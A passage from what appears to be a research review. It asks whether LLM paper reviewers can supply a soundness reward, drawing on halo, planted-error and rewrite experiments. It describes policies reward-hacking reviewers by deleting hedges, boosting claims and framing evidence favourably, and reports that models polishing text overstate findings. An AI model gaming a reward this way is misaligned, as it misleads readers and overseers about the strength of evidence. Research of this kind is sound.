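
But this compared LLMs on Portuguese competencies with humans on English traits. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the humans and fitted a single model to all the scores. The result reversed, even though the human scores hadn't changed. On one set, the median judge now had a residual halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the other, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

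Arithmetic probably explains much of the jump. If one of two raters scores an essay a full point higher than the other does on every trait, a model fitted to both puts the essay's quality about halfway between them, leaving only half a point of that rater's preference in the residuals. With thirteen raters, one person's extra point moves the estimate by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the preference stays in the residuals and looks like halo. The eleven LLM judges also outnumber the two humans, so if the LLMs agree on an essay and the humans rate it differently, the model treats the LLMs' ratings as the essay's quality and the humans' disagreement as halo.

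For these reasons the reversed result isn't good evidence that humans have the larger halo either, and Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. The reversal does show that a residual halo figure means little unless you know which other raters were in the model. The same would be true of a figure calculated from a conference's soundness ratings.

A more reliable practical finding from the same audit is that asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved residual halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced it in five of the six judges tested. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also score one criterion at a time in their main setting, and cite Thorndike and Cooper as part of the reason. Separate calls let an LLM score soundness without having just scored presentation, whereas a human reviewer remembers the paper from one box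 on the form to the next. But the LLM still reads the same prose, so a separate call can't remove any effect the prose has on the soundness judgment itself.

Earlier LLM judges were swayed by style much more crudely. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to compare chatbot answers on five criteria and then overall. Across the chatbots, style scores correlated at 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness. This doesn't show that style drove the overall scores, since better chatbots may also have better style. Editing one chatbot's answers gave stronger evidence. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts, lowered it by 96%. Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

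### A meaningless equation and imperfect English

Experiments on human readers can avoid the ambiguity by changing the text while keeping the research the same. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees, mostly master's degrees, and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end. The sentence presented an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

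The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The standard deviation was 21 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8. The effect depended heavily on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Readers | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

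Machine learning reviewers mostly belong in the first row, which is somewhat reassuring. But with 69 readers, the interval for that group runs from about −6 to +3, so the equation could still have a small benefit. Even zero effect would not be ideal, because a reader who noticed that the equation was nonsense should have marked the abstract down. On average, these readers didn't do so by any detectable amount. Experience didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports.

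The experiment also doesn't show how readers respond to notation that makes sense but isn't needed, which a policy would be more likely to produce. Eriksson's readers judged general quality from an abstract and weren't asked for a separate soundness score. Other experiments test whether formal language sways LLM reviewers.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, came closer to a content-preserving rewrite. They made two versions of each of four abstracts about language and communication research. One version was in standard academic English. They created the other by having the text translated into Chinese and back, then editing it so that the science was the same and the English was understandable but clearly not native-like. Scholars rated scientific quality on a five-point scale and rated clarity separately.

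In the analysis planned in advance, the non-standard versions got lower ratings for scientific quality ($p = 0.048$). The estimate implies that non-standard English cut the odds of a higher rating to about a quarter, but it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 99% of the original odds.

The study was also poorly executed. Of 96 people who saw a working survey, 43 rated no abstracts and only 37 rated all four. Because of a set-up mistake, half the participants saw only standard English. When Politzer-Ahles and colleagues analysed only the people who had finished, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). They call the results inconclusive. They also didn't check whether readers understood the two versions equally well, so confusion could explain part of any real effect.

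If the effect is real, the English influenced the quality rating even though reviewers were also asked to rate clarity. That would be evidence against the idea that a separate presentation score lets reviewers express their opinion of the prose there instead of in the quality rating. It would be weaker evidence about training a policy, because a modern language model already writes standard English and has little clumsy grammar left to fix. Training would be affected only if further changes in style still raised the rating.

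### What reviewers miss

A rating can depend on the science only if the reviewer notices when the science is bad. Long before LLM reviewers existed, medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test whether reviewers would notice them.

In a trial reported in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* took a paper the journal had accepted, modified it to contain eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. The trial mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would improve reviews, and neither helped reviewers find more weaknesses.

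Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, published in 2008. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made only a small difference. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection.

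The result closest to a soundness rating comes from William Baxt and colleagues, who sent an invented drug trial with 10 major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal in the 1990s. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% didn't realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

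These studies are old, and their figures can't be applied directly to machine learning. Clinical trials have standard faults that reviewers can learn to look for, while a machine learning paper may have problems in code that no reviewer runs, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to catch more of the errors there. The studies do support a connection between noticing errors and giving a worse verdict, which means human judgments respond to soundness when the reviewer sees the flaw. When the reviewer misses it, the verdict has to rest on something else, and the paper's general appearance is always available.

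Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each had an independent 29% chance of catching an error would catch it 64% of the time, but some errors are easy to catch and others are missed by almost everyone, so the hard ones still go unnoticed. Averaging the ratings also weakens the effect of one careful reviewer who finds an error. If that reviewer rates soundness 1 and two colleagues rate it 3, the paper averages 2.3, which is close to the average for withdrawn papers at ICLR and well above what a paper with a fatal flaw deserves.

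### When complex prose stops impressing reviewers

Reviewers' habits can also change. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing went with worse outcomes once a paper showed signs of LLM help, the reverse of the pattern in other papers. The reversal appeared whether they measured complexity with a readability formula, by syllables per word, or by the share of clauses built on present participles. It also appeared for promotional language, which is closer to the confident wording that a policy might learn.

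One explanation is that reviewers have seen many fluent, elaborate papers with little content and no longer give a paper the benefit of the doubt for being fluent. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) gives this some support from interviews about computer science publishing. Reviewers said they now take a ChatGPT-like style as a sign of who the authors are, and authors described editing their text to remove anything that might mark them as non-native speakers. So reviewers notice the style, but at least some of them use it to guess the authors' background, which has nothing to do with soundness.

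The other explanation, which involves no learning, is that authors with weaker results may lean on an LLM more heavily, and heavier use makes the prose more complex. Reviewers who judged only the science would then still give the more complex LLM-assisted papers lower scores. Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers, so they can't tell these explanations apart. Comparing scores for the same research before and after a content-preserving rewrite could, because discounting would lower the score of the version with more elaborate prose, while the second explanation predicts no change.

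Even if reviewers have learned, they may have learned to discount complex prose only when it looks LLM-assisted. Over the same period, complex prose was still associated with success in papers that didn't look LLM-assisted. If that association reflects what reviewers reward, a policy would score best by writing elaborately without sounding like a language model, and training it to maximize reviewers' scores could produce that style. Kusumegi and colleagues also expect reviewers who can no longer rely on prose to fall back on the authors' reputation and institution. That would protect a human conference from some gaming but disadvantage unknown authors, and it wouldn't help a designer whose drafts all come from the same system.

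### Training on human ratings and testing against them

Individual human ratings are very noisy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers' pre-discussion scores for the same paper, across 112,180 pairs at ICLR 2026. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 at a 2023 neuroscience conference where each abstract had about nine reviews. Adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers only raised it to just under 0.19. At ICLR 2023, agreement was better among confident reviewers, reaching 0.49 for those who gave themselves the highest confidence score, but only 10% of reviewers did.

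If a score is the paper's merit plus an independent error for each reviewer, a correlation of $r$ between two reviewers means that merit accounts for a share $r$ of the variation in a single score. For the average of $k$ reviewers, the share is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.18$ between reviewers, the average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.47, and reaching 0.8 would take 19 reviews. These correlations are for overall scores. Soundness ratings might be more reliable because they depend less on taste, or less reliable because flaws are hard to find.

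A developer can get around the noise in individual reviews by training an LLM reviewer on tens of thousands of them, since personal quirks mostly cancel out. But averaging removes only errors that differ between reviewers, so the model learns both their shared ability to recognize good research and any shared bias toward polish. More reviews would teach the model that bias more precisely.

Human ratings also increasingly come from reviews written with LLMs. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that an earlier analysis had identified as generated or heavily edited by LLMs. These reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity. A developer who trains a soundness reward on them is copying another model's habits and may mistake those habits for expert judgment, even though less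 attention to clarity might seem useful for such a reward. Kitch and Shah's data includes the same reviews, although they found similar results for 2025.

Another problem is that high agreement with human soundness ratings can't show that a reward is safe from gaming. Suppose a paper contains an error of the kind that 70% of reviewers miss. An LLM reviewer that catches it and lowers the soundness rating will disagree with most of the humans, so a benchmark that treats human ratings as ground truth will penalize it for being right. An LLM reviewer that misses the same errors as the humans and favors the same prose will score well.

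Human ratings are still useful for coarse comparisons. The 0.87-point gap in soundness between withdrawn papers and orals surely reflects some real difference in the research, and an LLM reviewer that couldn't reproduce it would be a poor reward. Answering finer questions requires planted errors and content-preserving rewrites, where the tester knows the right answer in advance. Reviewers' specific criticisms may also make better training data than their scores, because someone can check whether a control is really missing. Checking takes the most work, but a developer can't skip it, because Ryu and colleagues found that many soundness criticisms are unreliable.

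## Whether confident wording raises soundness ratings

Suppose two papers report the same experiment with the same numbers, but one contains the sentence "These results clearly show that pruning reduces training cost" and the other "These results suggest that pruning may reduce training cost." Linguists call words like "suggest" and "may" hedges, because they limit the writer's commitment to a claim, and words like "clearly" and "show" boosters, because they strengthen it. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, examined 56 research papers from eight disciplines and found that the use of both varied widely by discipline.

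A policy can easily replace the second sentence with the first. If the soundness rating then rises, this is about the easiest way to appear rigorous, since the policy doesn't even have to invent a table. There was reason to expect a rise, because *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had already found that LLM judges marked down text containing words that show how sure the writer is, especially words that express doubt.

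### The same paper in two tones

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran the test on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper section by section, once with more boosters and fewer hedges and once with fewer boosters and more hedges. Its instructions ruled out changes to facts, numbers, citations and the scope of the claims. The model also wrote two fully grammatical versions, one with features typical of native academic English and one with features typical of non-native academic English, which differed in features such as vocabulary range and sentence variety.

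Six LLM reviewers read one version at a time. They scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 10. Clarity corresponds to the presentation rating at a conference like ICML, and soundness and evidence together correspond to the soundness rating. "Soundness" covers the validity of the method, and "evidence" covers whether the experiments support the claims.

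For each reviewer, Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted how many papers scored higher in the confident version and how many in the hedged version, leaving out ties. They then used a sign test to calculate how likely such an uneven split would be if each version had an equal chance of scoring higher. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, the confident version scored higher on about 200 papers and the hedged version on about 30, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

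| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

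All six reviewers favored the confident versions overall, though by very different margins. A paper counted as accepted if its overall score was above 4.5. Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper above that threshold, so their verdicts almost never changed.

Some verdicts would change even without any bias, because these models' scores for the same paper vary between runs. The native and non-native versions provide a baseline for these changes. Sonnet accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one, so a split of 21.0% to 2.8% is far outside its usual noise. Gemini is much noisier. Its repeated scores for one paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, against about 0.5 for Sonnet, and its split of 15.1% to 10.1% differs only modestly from its split of 11.1% to 10.9% between the two language versions.

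### Results by criterion

A soundness reward wouldn't use the overall score, so the scores for individual criteria matter more. Compared with hedged wording, confident wording raised the soundness, significance and evidence scores from all six reviewers. It raised clarity scores from only three. Sonnet gave the confident version the higher clarity score 10 times as often as the hedged one, GLM did so 5 times as often, and GPT-5.5 did so 2.1 times as often. The difference was not significant for the other three.

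Language proficiency had nearly the opposite effect. Four of the six reviewers gave native-style versions higher clarity scores more often, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1, but scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed.

Separate scores therefore limited the effect of one of the two cues to a single score, but not the effect of confident wording. A designer who rewarded soundness and evidence but not clarity would drop the score that confident wording changed least consistently and keep two that it changed for every reviewer.

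The reviewers seem to take a confident statement as information about the research. This doesn't look like an ordinary halo effect, in which pleasant prose raises every score, because the native-style versions gained on clarity but not on soundness. The reviewers' written comments also fit this interpretation, since they were more favorable about the methodology, theory and contribution of the confident versions. Comments on presentation improved even more, but these changes had almost no correlation with changes in the overall score (0.04).

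The prompt described a sound method as, among other things, "clearly explained", so clearer writing could legitimately raise soundness ratings somewhat. But this probably can't explain the result. Three reviewers gave higher soundness ratings with no detectable change in their clarity ratings, and the native-style versions were rated clearer but no sounder. The evidence score also rose with all six reviewers, although its definition doesn't mention explanation.

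Rougher English might still lower an LLM's soundness rating, because the non-native versions tested had no errors, whereas the abstracts that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues showed to human readers had visibly non-native grammar. GPT-5.5 could detect the difference between the native and non-native versions, since it favored the native version 6.8 times as often as the other when told to give style substantial weight. Without that instruction, confidence mattered much more than language proficiency. On a subset of 126 papers, four of the six reviewers significantly preferred confident non-native writing to hedged native writing.

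Language proficiency had no significant effect on the overall rating either, so switching to soundness would remove a kind of gaming that these reviewers weren't rewarding anyway.

### How much of the effect is a penalty for hedging

A gap between confident and hedged versions could mean that confidence helps, that hedging hurts, or both. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore had the same reviewers score the original papers. These are the average overall scores, with the non-native versions added for comparison:

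| Reviewer | Original | Non-native | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above the originals, while Sonnet and Gemini scored them significantly below.

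The originals are an imperfect baseline, though, because the rewriting instructions also required Opus to delete every reference to an appendix, which may have made all the rewritten papers look less thorough. The non-native versions are a fairer comparison because they lost the same references and contain as many hedges as the originals. Every reviewer scored the confident versions within about 0.1 points of the non-native versions, and the hedged versions 0.1 to 0.8 points below them. Nearly all of the effect on the overall score therefore looks like a penalty for hedging. The criterion scores compare only the confident and hedged versions, so the confident versions may well rate higher on soundness only because reviewers penalized the hedged ones.

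Part of the imbalance comes from how far each rewrite moved the text:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Hedged | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The hedged versions have about nine times as many hedges as the originals. The confident versions couldn't differ as much, because the originals had few hedges to remove, which is normal for the field. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after LLMs came into use. The experiment therefore compares roughly normal prose with prose far more cautious than machine learning reviewers usually see, and milder hedging might lower ratings much less. Still, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with other rewriting models. Cautious wording of claims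 lowered overall scores by 0.35 points, while assertive wording raised them by 0.19, and the contrast was larger in soundness than in presentation.

Heavy hedging may also have changed what the papers said. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured factual consistency with AlignScore, which automatically compares each rewrite with its original. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged versions 0.895. Deleting hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the hedged score to 0.935, so the added words explain over half of the gap but not all of it.

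The sample rewrites of their own paper suggest that rewording might also have changed the paper's claims. The hedged version changes a statement that they evaluate content integrity to one that they "attempt to assess" it. A reviewer could reasonably have less faith in a check that the authors only attempted. The confident version similarly turns a requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content into a statement that it does.

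If a hedge weakens only the conclusion, however, the soundness rating moved in the wrong direction. Showing that pruning *may* reduce training cost takes less evidence than showing that it does. The same evidence therefore supports the hedged claim better, and a rating of how well the evidence supports the claims should stay the same or go up. Hedged descriptions of the method can justify some of the drop, but it's hard to see how they could justify a drop caused by more modest conclusions.

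To separate hedges from boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the finished versions using word lists and gave the results to three of the reviewers:

- Adding hedges to the confident versions, up to 7.0 per 1,000 words, lowered scores with all three. Sonnet preferred the unedited version on 39% of papers and the edited one on 6%.
- Removing boosters from the confident versions made a significant difference only with Sonnet, which preferred to keep them (23% to 14%).
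- Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered scores with all three.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that reviewers consistently penalize hedging and that boosters don't necessarily help. The last result complicates this because inserting boosters into hedged text can produce contradictions like "clearly may", and inserting hedges by rule can be just as clumsy. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, added boosters lowered ratings about as much as added hedges did, so the drops may reflect awkward insertions in general. Sonnet's ratings changed much more with hedges than with boosters, which makes them the best evidence for a penalty on hedging itself.

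In 85% of the confident and hedged pairs, the overall scores differed by no more than one point out of 10, and fewer than 4% of pairs differed by two or more points on any criterion. The preference comes from small shifts across many papers rather than large drops in a few. It was statistically significant among both accepted and rejected papers for every reviewer except Gemini, which showed no significant preference on the rejected ones.

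### Whether tone carries real information

Reviewers may have good reason to pay attention to tone. Authors know things that don't appear in the manuscript, such as how many runs failed before one worked, and their doubts may show in how they write.

In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) analyzed 299 attempts to replicate studies in psychology and behavioral economics, 42% of which succeeded. After controlling for many features of the studies, including topic, sample size and p-value, they found that words of certainty were more common in studies that replicated, and vague, abstract language in those that didn't. Adding the studies' text to a statistical model slightly improved its predictions of replication, from 0.696 to 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

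This gives less support to confident wording than it first appears to. The certainty words in the analysis are mostly terms like "all", "total" and "completed", which can be signs of a precise description. Positive words such as "strong" and "important" were associated with failure to replicate, as were "showed" and "revealed", though less reliably. A policy trained to sound confident could easily pick up these words. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* also points out that a model trained to predict replication from manuscripts may learn the writing style of a subfield instead of the reliability of its results. Herzenstein and colleagues' controls for discipline and keywords reduce that risk but can't rule it out.

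Norms for how strongly to state a claim also differ between fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences, perhaps because people are less predictable than equations. A reviewer who expected the same confidence in every field would then underrate careful work on people.

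Psychologists can even rate studies as sounder when the wording is cautious. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, showed 142 researchers and students abstracts of invented observational studies. Some abstracts used causal language and others used phrases like "is associated with". Readers rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the wording was cautious. The size of the effect is uncertain, because more than half the participants couldn't correctly say how many of their abstracts used causal language, and only 55 met all the criteria planned in advance.

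Psychology has a norm against causal claims from such studies, so these readers may have been rewarding authors who followed it. But the study design was the same under either wording. Readers were also at least as willing to accept policy recommendations from the cautious abstracts, even though the recommendations made sense only if the relationship was causal. A model trained on these ratings could learn to game them by writing "is associated with" to appear rigorous while still recommending the intervention.

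As with ablation tables, a confident tone stops being informative once a writer can adopt it whatever the evidence. A policy rewarded for confidence would write confidently even when the evidence was weak, much as Opus did when instructed to. So even if a reviewer is right to trust confident authors when reading ordinary papers, that reviewer's ratings would be a poor source of rewards.

### What a policy would learn about stating uncertainty

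Training on such a reward probably wouldn't teach a policy to boast, since the confident versions scored only slightly higher than ordinary prose, but it would push the policy to drop its remaining hedges. If a designer built training pairs from drafts that differ only in tone, as these versions did, and preferred the draft with the higher overall score, the confident draft would win about seven times out of eight with Sonnet and 57% of the time with Gemini, excluding ties. This kind of training uses only the order of the scores, so the small size of the differences gives little protection. A soundness reward would create the same pressure, since all six reviewers favored the confident versions on soundness. A policy that searches for high-scoring wording may also find phrases that work better than these.

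Language models tend to remove caution when asked to improve a text. In a preliminary test on synthetic paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave models a suitably hedged paragraph and asked for a more polished and compelling version. Even when told to stay within the evidence, the models dropped hedges, added unsupported numbers or otherwise overstated the findings in 60–63% of the revisions. A reward that penalizes hedging would strengthen this tendency, which developers already have trouble suppressing.

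Losing hedges would matter most where they give the reader information, such as that an improvement appeared on only one of two datasets. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't test such hedges. Their hedged versions added caution throughout the paper, even to statements the authors had no reason to doubt. A reviewer might well dislike that and still reward a paper that is firm about its main result and tentative about a weak one. An experiment that hedged only the poorly supported claims would show much more about what a soundness reward teaches.

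The rewrites also didn't change any numbers, so they give no evidence of a penalty for reporting wide error bars or a failed run. A designer could ask the policy to express uncertainty in numbers wherever possible. Reviewers could also check those numbers against the experiment's logs, which they can't do with a word like "may".

Picking the reviewer that agrees best with humans wouldn't avoid the problem. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared three of their AI reviewers with human scores for the original papers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Sonnet agreed best, at 0.882, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording. GPT-5.5 reached 0.811 and Gemini 0.791, while one human reviewer compared with the others reached 0.835.

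Changing the instructions may help more, though the evidence is mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive and measured how far LLM judges' verdicts moved toward it. They moved by at most 2 percentage points under one way of prompting the judge and by 8 to 14 points under another. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues shortened the reviewing instructions for Sonnet in two ways, Sonnet still preferred the confident versions at least seven times as often as the hedged ones.

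## Evidence framing, formal language and stricter instructions

A writer can put the best result first, make an ordinary procedure sound formal, or make a narrow finding read like a general one, all without changing the research. Li and colleagues tested six such changes separately, so their results show which ones raise the soundness rating and which mainly affect other scores.

### Six ways to rewrite a paper

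The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of average human score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote the full text of every paper, changing one of six features at a time in each of two opposite directions and always starting from the original. This produced 2,880 rewrites. Another 1,200 rewrites changed all six features together, for a total of 4,080.

Five LLM reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) then scored the papers under a standard prompt and a strict one. The table gives the average change in overall rating from the original paper, across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both prompts. The last column shows how many of the 120 papers scored higher on average in the first version than in the second.

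| Feature | Versions | First version | Second version | Papers higher in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | emphasized / played down | +0.289 | −0.303 | 116 |
| Novelty stance | assertive / cautious | +0.187 | −0.353 | 117 |
| Scope | broad / narrow | +0.136 | −0.289 | 113 |
| Contributions | signposted / blended in | +0.192 | +0.049 | 79 |
| Technical register | formal / plain | +0.142 | +0.034 | 73 |
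| Vocabulary and syntax | complex / simple | +0.017 | +0.006 | 62 |

Evidence framing made the most difference. Emphasizing the evidence raised the share of reviews with a score of 6 or more, roughly a weak accept, by 6.9 percentage points, and playing it down lowered the share by 6.1. The effect was much larger for some combinations of models. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 gave a 6 or more to 50% of the original papers and to 70% of the versions in which Opus had emphasized the evidence.

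Only three of the six features have a second version that clearly lowered scores. In all three, the rewriters had to be more cautious, by adding qualifiers to claims, interpreting results in a more measured way, or setting clearer boundaries on the scope. Plainer language, simpler sentences and less signposting did not clearly lower scores. Most of the losses might therefore come from a single cause, the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues warn that the six features overlap and should not be read as six independent effects.

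The gains from emphasizing evidence look more distinctive, and they depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Opus's versions gained 0.32 points under the standard prompt and 0.56 under the strict one, while GPT-5.5's gained 0.08 and 0.19. The averages in the table probably understate how much a skilled rewriter can gain.

### From the overall rating to soundness

The useful comparison for a soundness reward is between the two versions of each feature, so this table gives the first version's average score minus the second's, on the 1-to-4 scales for soundness and presentation.

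| Feature | Soundness, standard prompt | Soundness, strict prompt | Presentation, standard prompt | Presentation, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty stance | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Scope | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Contributions | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Technical register | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

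Evidence framing and novelty stance changed soundness ratings far more than presentation ratings, although the rewriters had instructions to change only the presentation. The same paper also reports each reviewer's average soundness change over all 12 kinds of rewrite, which ranges only from −0.06 to +0.14. A reviewer could be very sensitive to framing and still show almost no average change, because increases and decreases cancel out. Under the standard prompt, for example, emphasizing evidence raised soundness by 0.088 and playing it down lowered it by 0.067, which averages to about 0.01.

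The soundness scale is only a third as long as the overall scale, so a soundness gap of 0.16 can't be compared directly with changes of 0.3 or more in the overall rating. Under the standard prompt, the gap between the two evidence versions covers 5.2% of both scales. Under the strict prompt, it covers 7.8% of the soundness scale and 8.0% of the overall scale. For novelty stance, the percentages on the two scales are almost as close. By this measure, switching from the overall rating to soundness wouldn't reduce the advantage of either kind of framing. The measure is rough, because selection depends on how large the effect is relative to other differences between drafts.

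The switch to soundness would do more to reduce the effect of scope framing. The gap between broad and narrow framing is 4.7% of the overall scale but only 2.4% of the soundness scale, because narrowing a paper's scope mainly lowered its contribution rating. Its soundness rating barely changed, which is how a soundness rating should behave. Broader framing raised soundness by 0.07 to 0.08, which is harder to defend. However, most rewrites in either direction raised soundness slightly, so some of this increase may come from having a capable model revise the text.

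Kousha (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found a related pattern across the fields of the UK's national research assessment. Abstracts that claimed novelty scored higher, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for rigor or significance. The study compared different papers, so the ones claiming novelty may really have been more original. Still, both studies suggest that separate scores direct some of the effect of novelty claims away from soundness. In Li and colleagues' data, assertive wording made a difference of 0.22 points in contribution ratings and 0.16 in soundness ratings under the standard prompt.

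These results also make the presentation rating a poor warning sign of gaming. Among rewrites of the same paper, changes in the overall rating correlated at only 0.02 to 0.24 with changes in presentation, and at 0.21 to 0.69 with changes in soundness, depending on the models and the prompt. When reviewers liked a rewrite more, they mostly rated the science higher, so framing could raise the soundness rating while the presentation rating stayed flat.

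### Whether emphasizing evidence is gaming

Some of the gains from evidence framing may be real. The rewriters had instructions to present results favorably, but also to make clear which method, baseline, metric and dataset each comparison involved. A reviewer who can tell what a method was compared with has better grounds for trusting the result, and may reasonably give the paper a higher soundness rating. Because both requests were in one prompt, the experiment can't separate the effect of clearer comparisons from the effect of favorable presentation.

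The played-down versions lost about 0.07 in soundness under both prompts, which is harder to justify. The rewriters had to keep every reported result and add context around the comparisons, and extra context shouldn't make a claim look less well supported. The drop would be fair only if the rewriters made the results hard to find in practice.

Some rewrites may have altered what a paper claimed. The rewriters could reword captions and tables as well as the main text. A program checked that equations, code, citations and labels survived, but it didn't check the meaning of each sentence. Li and colleagues deliberately didn't require sentence-by-sentence equivalence, because they wanted to allow as much change in presentation as possible. The rewrites therefore preserve content more loosely than a strict test would require.

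A better experiment would split the evidence rewrite in two. One version would spell out each comparison in neutral language, and the other would only add phrases like "a substantial margin" to the existing comparisons. If soundness scores rose only with the first, a soundness reward would be teaching the policy something useful. Giving the rewrites to human reviewers would also help, because Li and colleagues used only LLMs and didn't test whether people would react the same way.

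### Formal language and equations

Formal language raised scores slightly. Papers scored about a tenth of a point higher overall in the formal version than in the plain one, and the gap in soundness was 0.04 under the standard prompt and 0.06 under the strict one. The formal version did better for 73 papers and the plain version for 40. An effect this small counts against the strongest form of the worry about formalism, that reviewers will take a formal manner as proof of rigor. Some of the gain may be deserved, since the rewriters had to be more precise as well as more formal.

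When LLM reviewers read the same full paper in simple and complex styles, elaborate vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference to the overall rating and slightly lowered the presentation rating. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) found that in many fields, complex language and length were more closely associated with ChatGPT's quality scores than with experts' scores. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts, and the study didn't test cause and effect. Complex abstracts may describe different kinds of research, or longer ones may simply give the model more information.

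None of this settles what happens with mathematics. The rewriters had to leave every formula as it was, so a policy might still gain by adding definitions, lemmas or a decorative theorem. The other evidence on equations is mostly correlational:

- Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, compared LLM and human ratings of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. With all four LLMs they tested, a higher density of formulas went with a lower LLM rating relative to the human one, after they adjusted for other features of the papers and authors.
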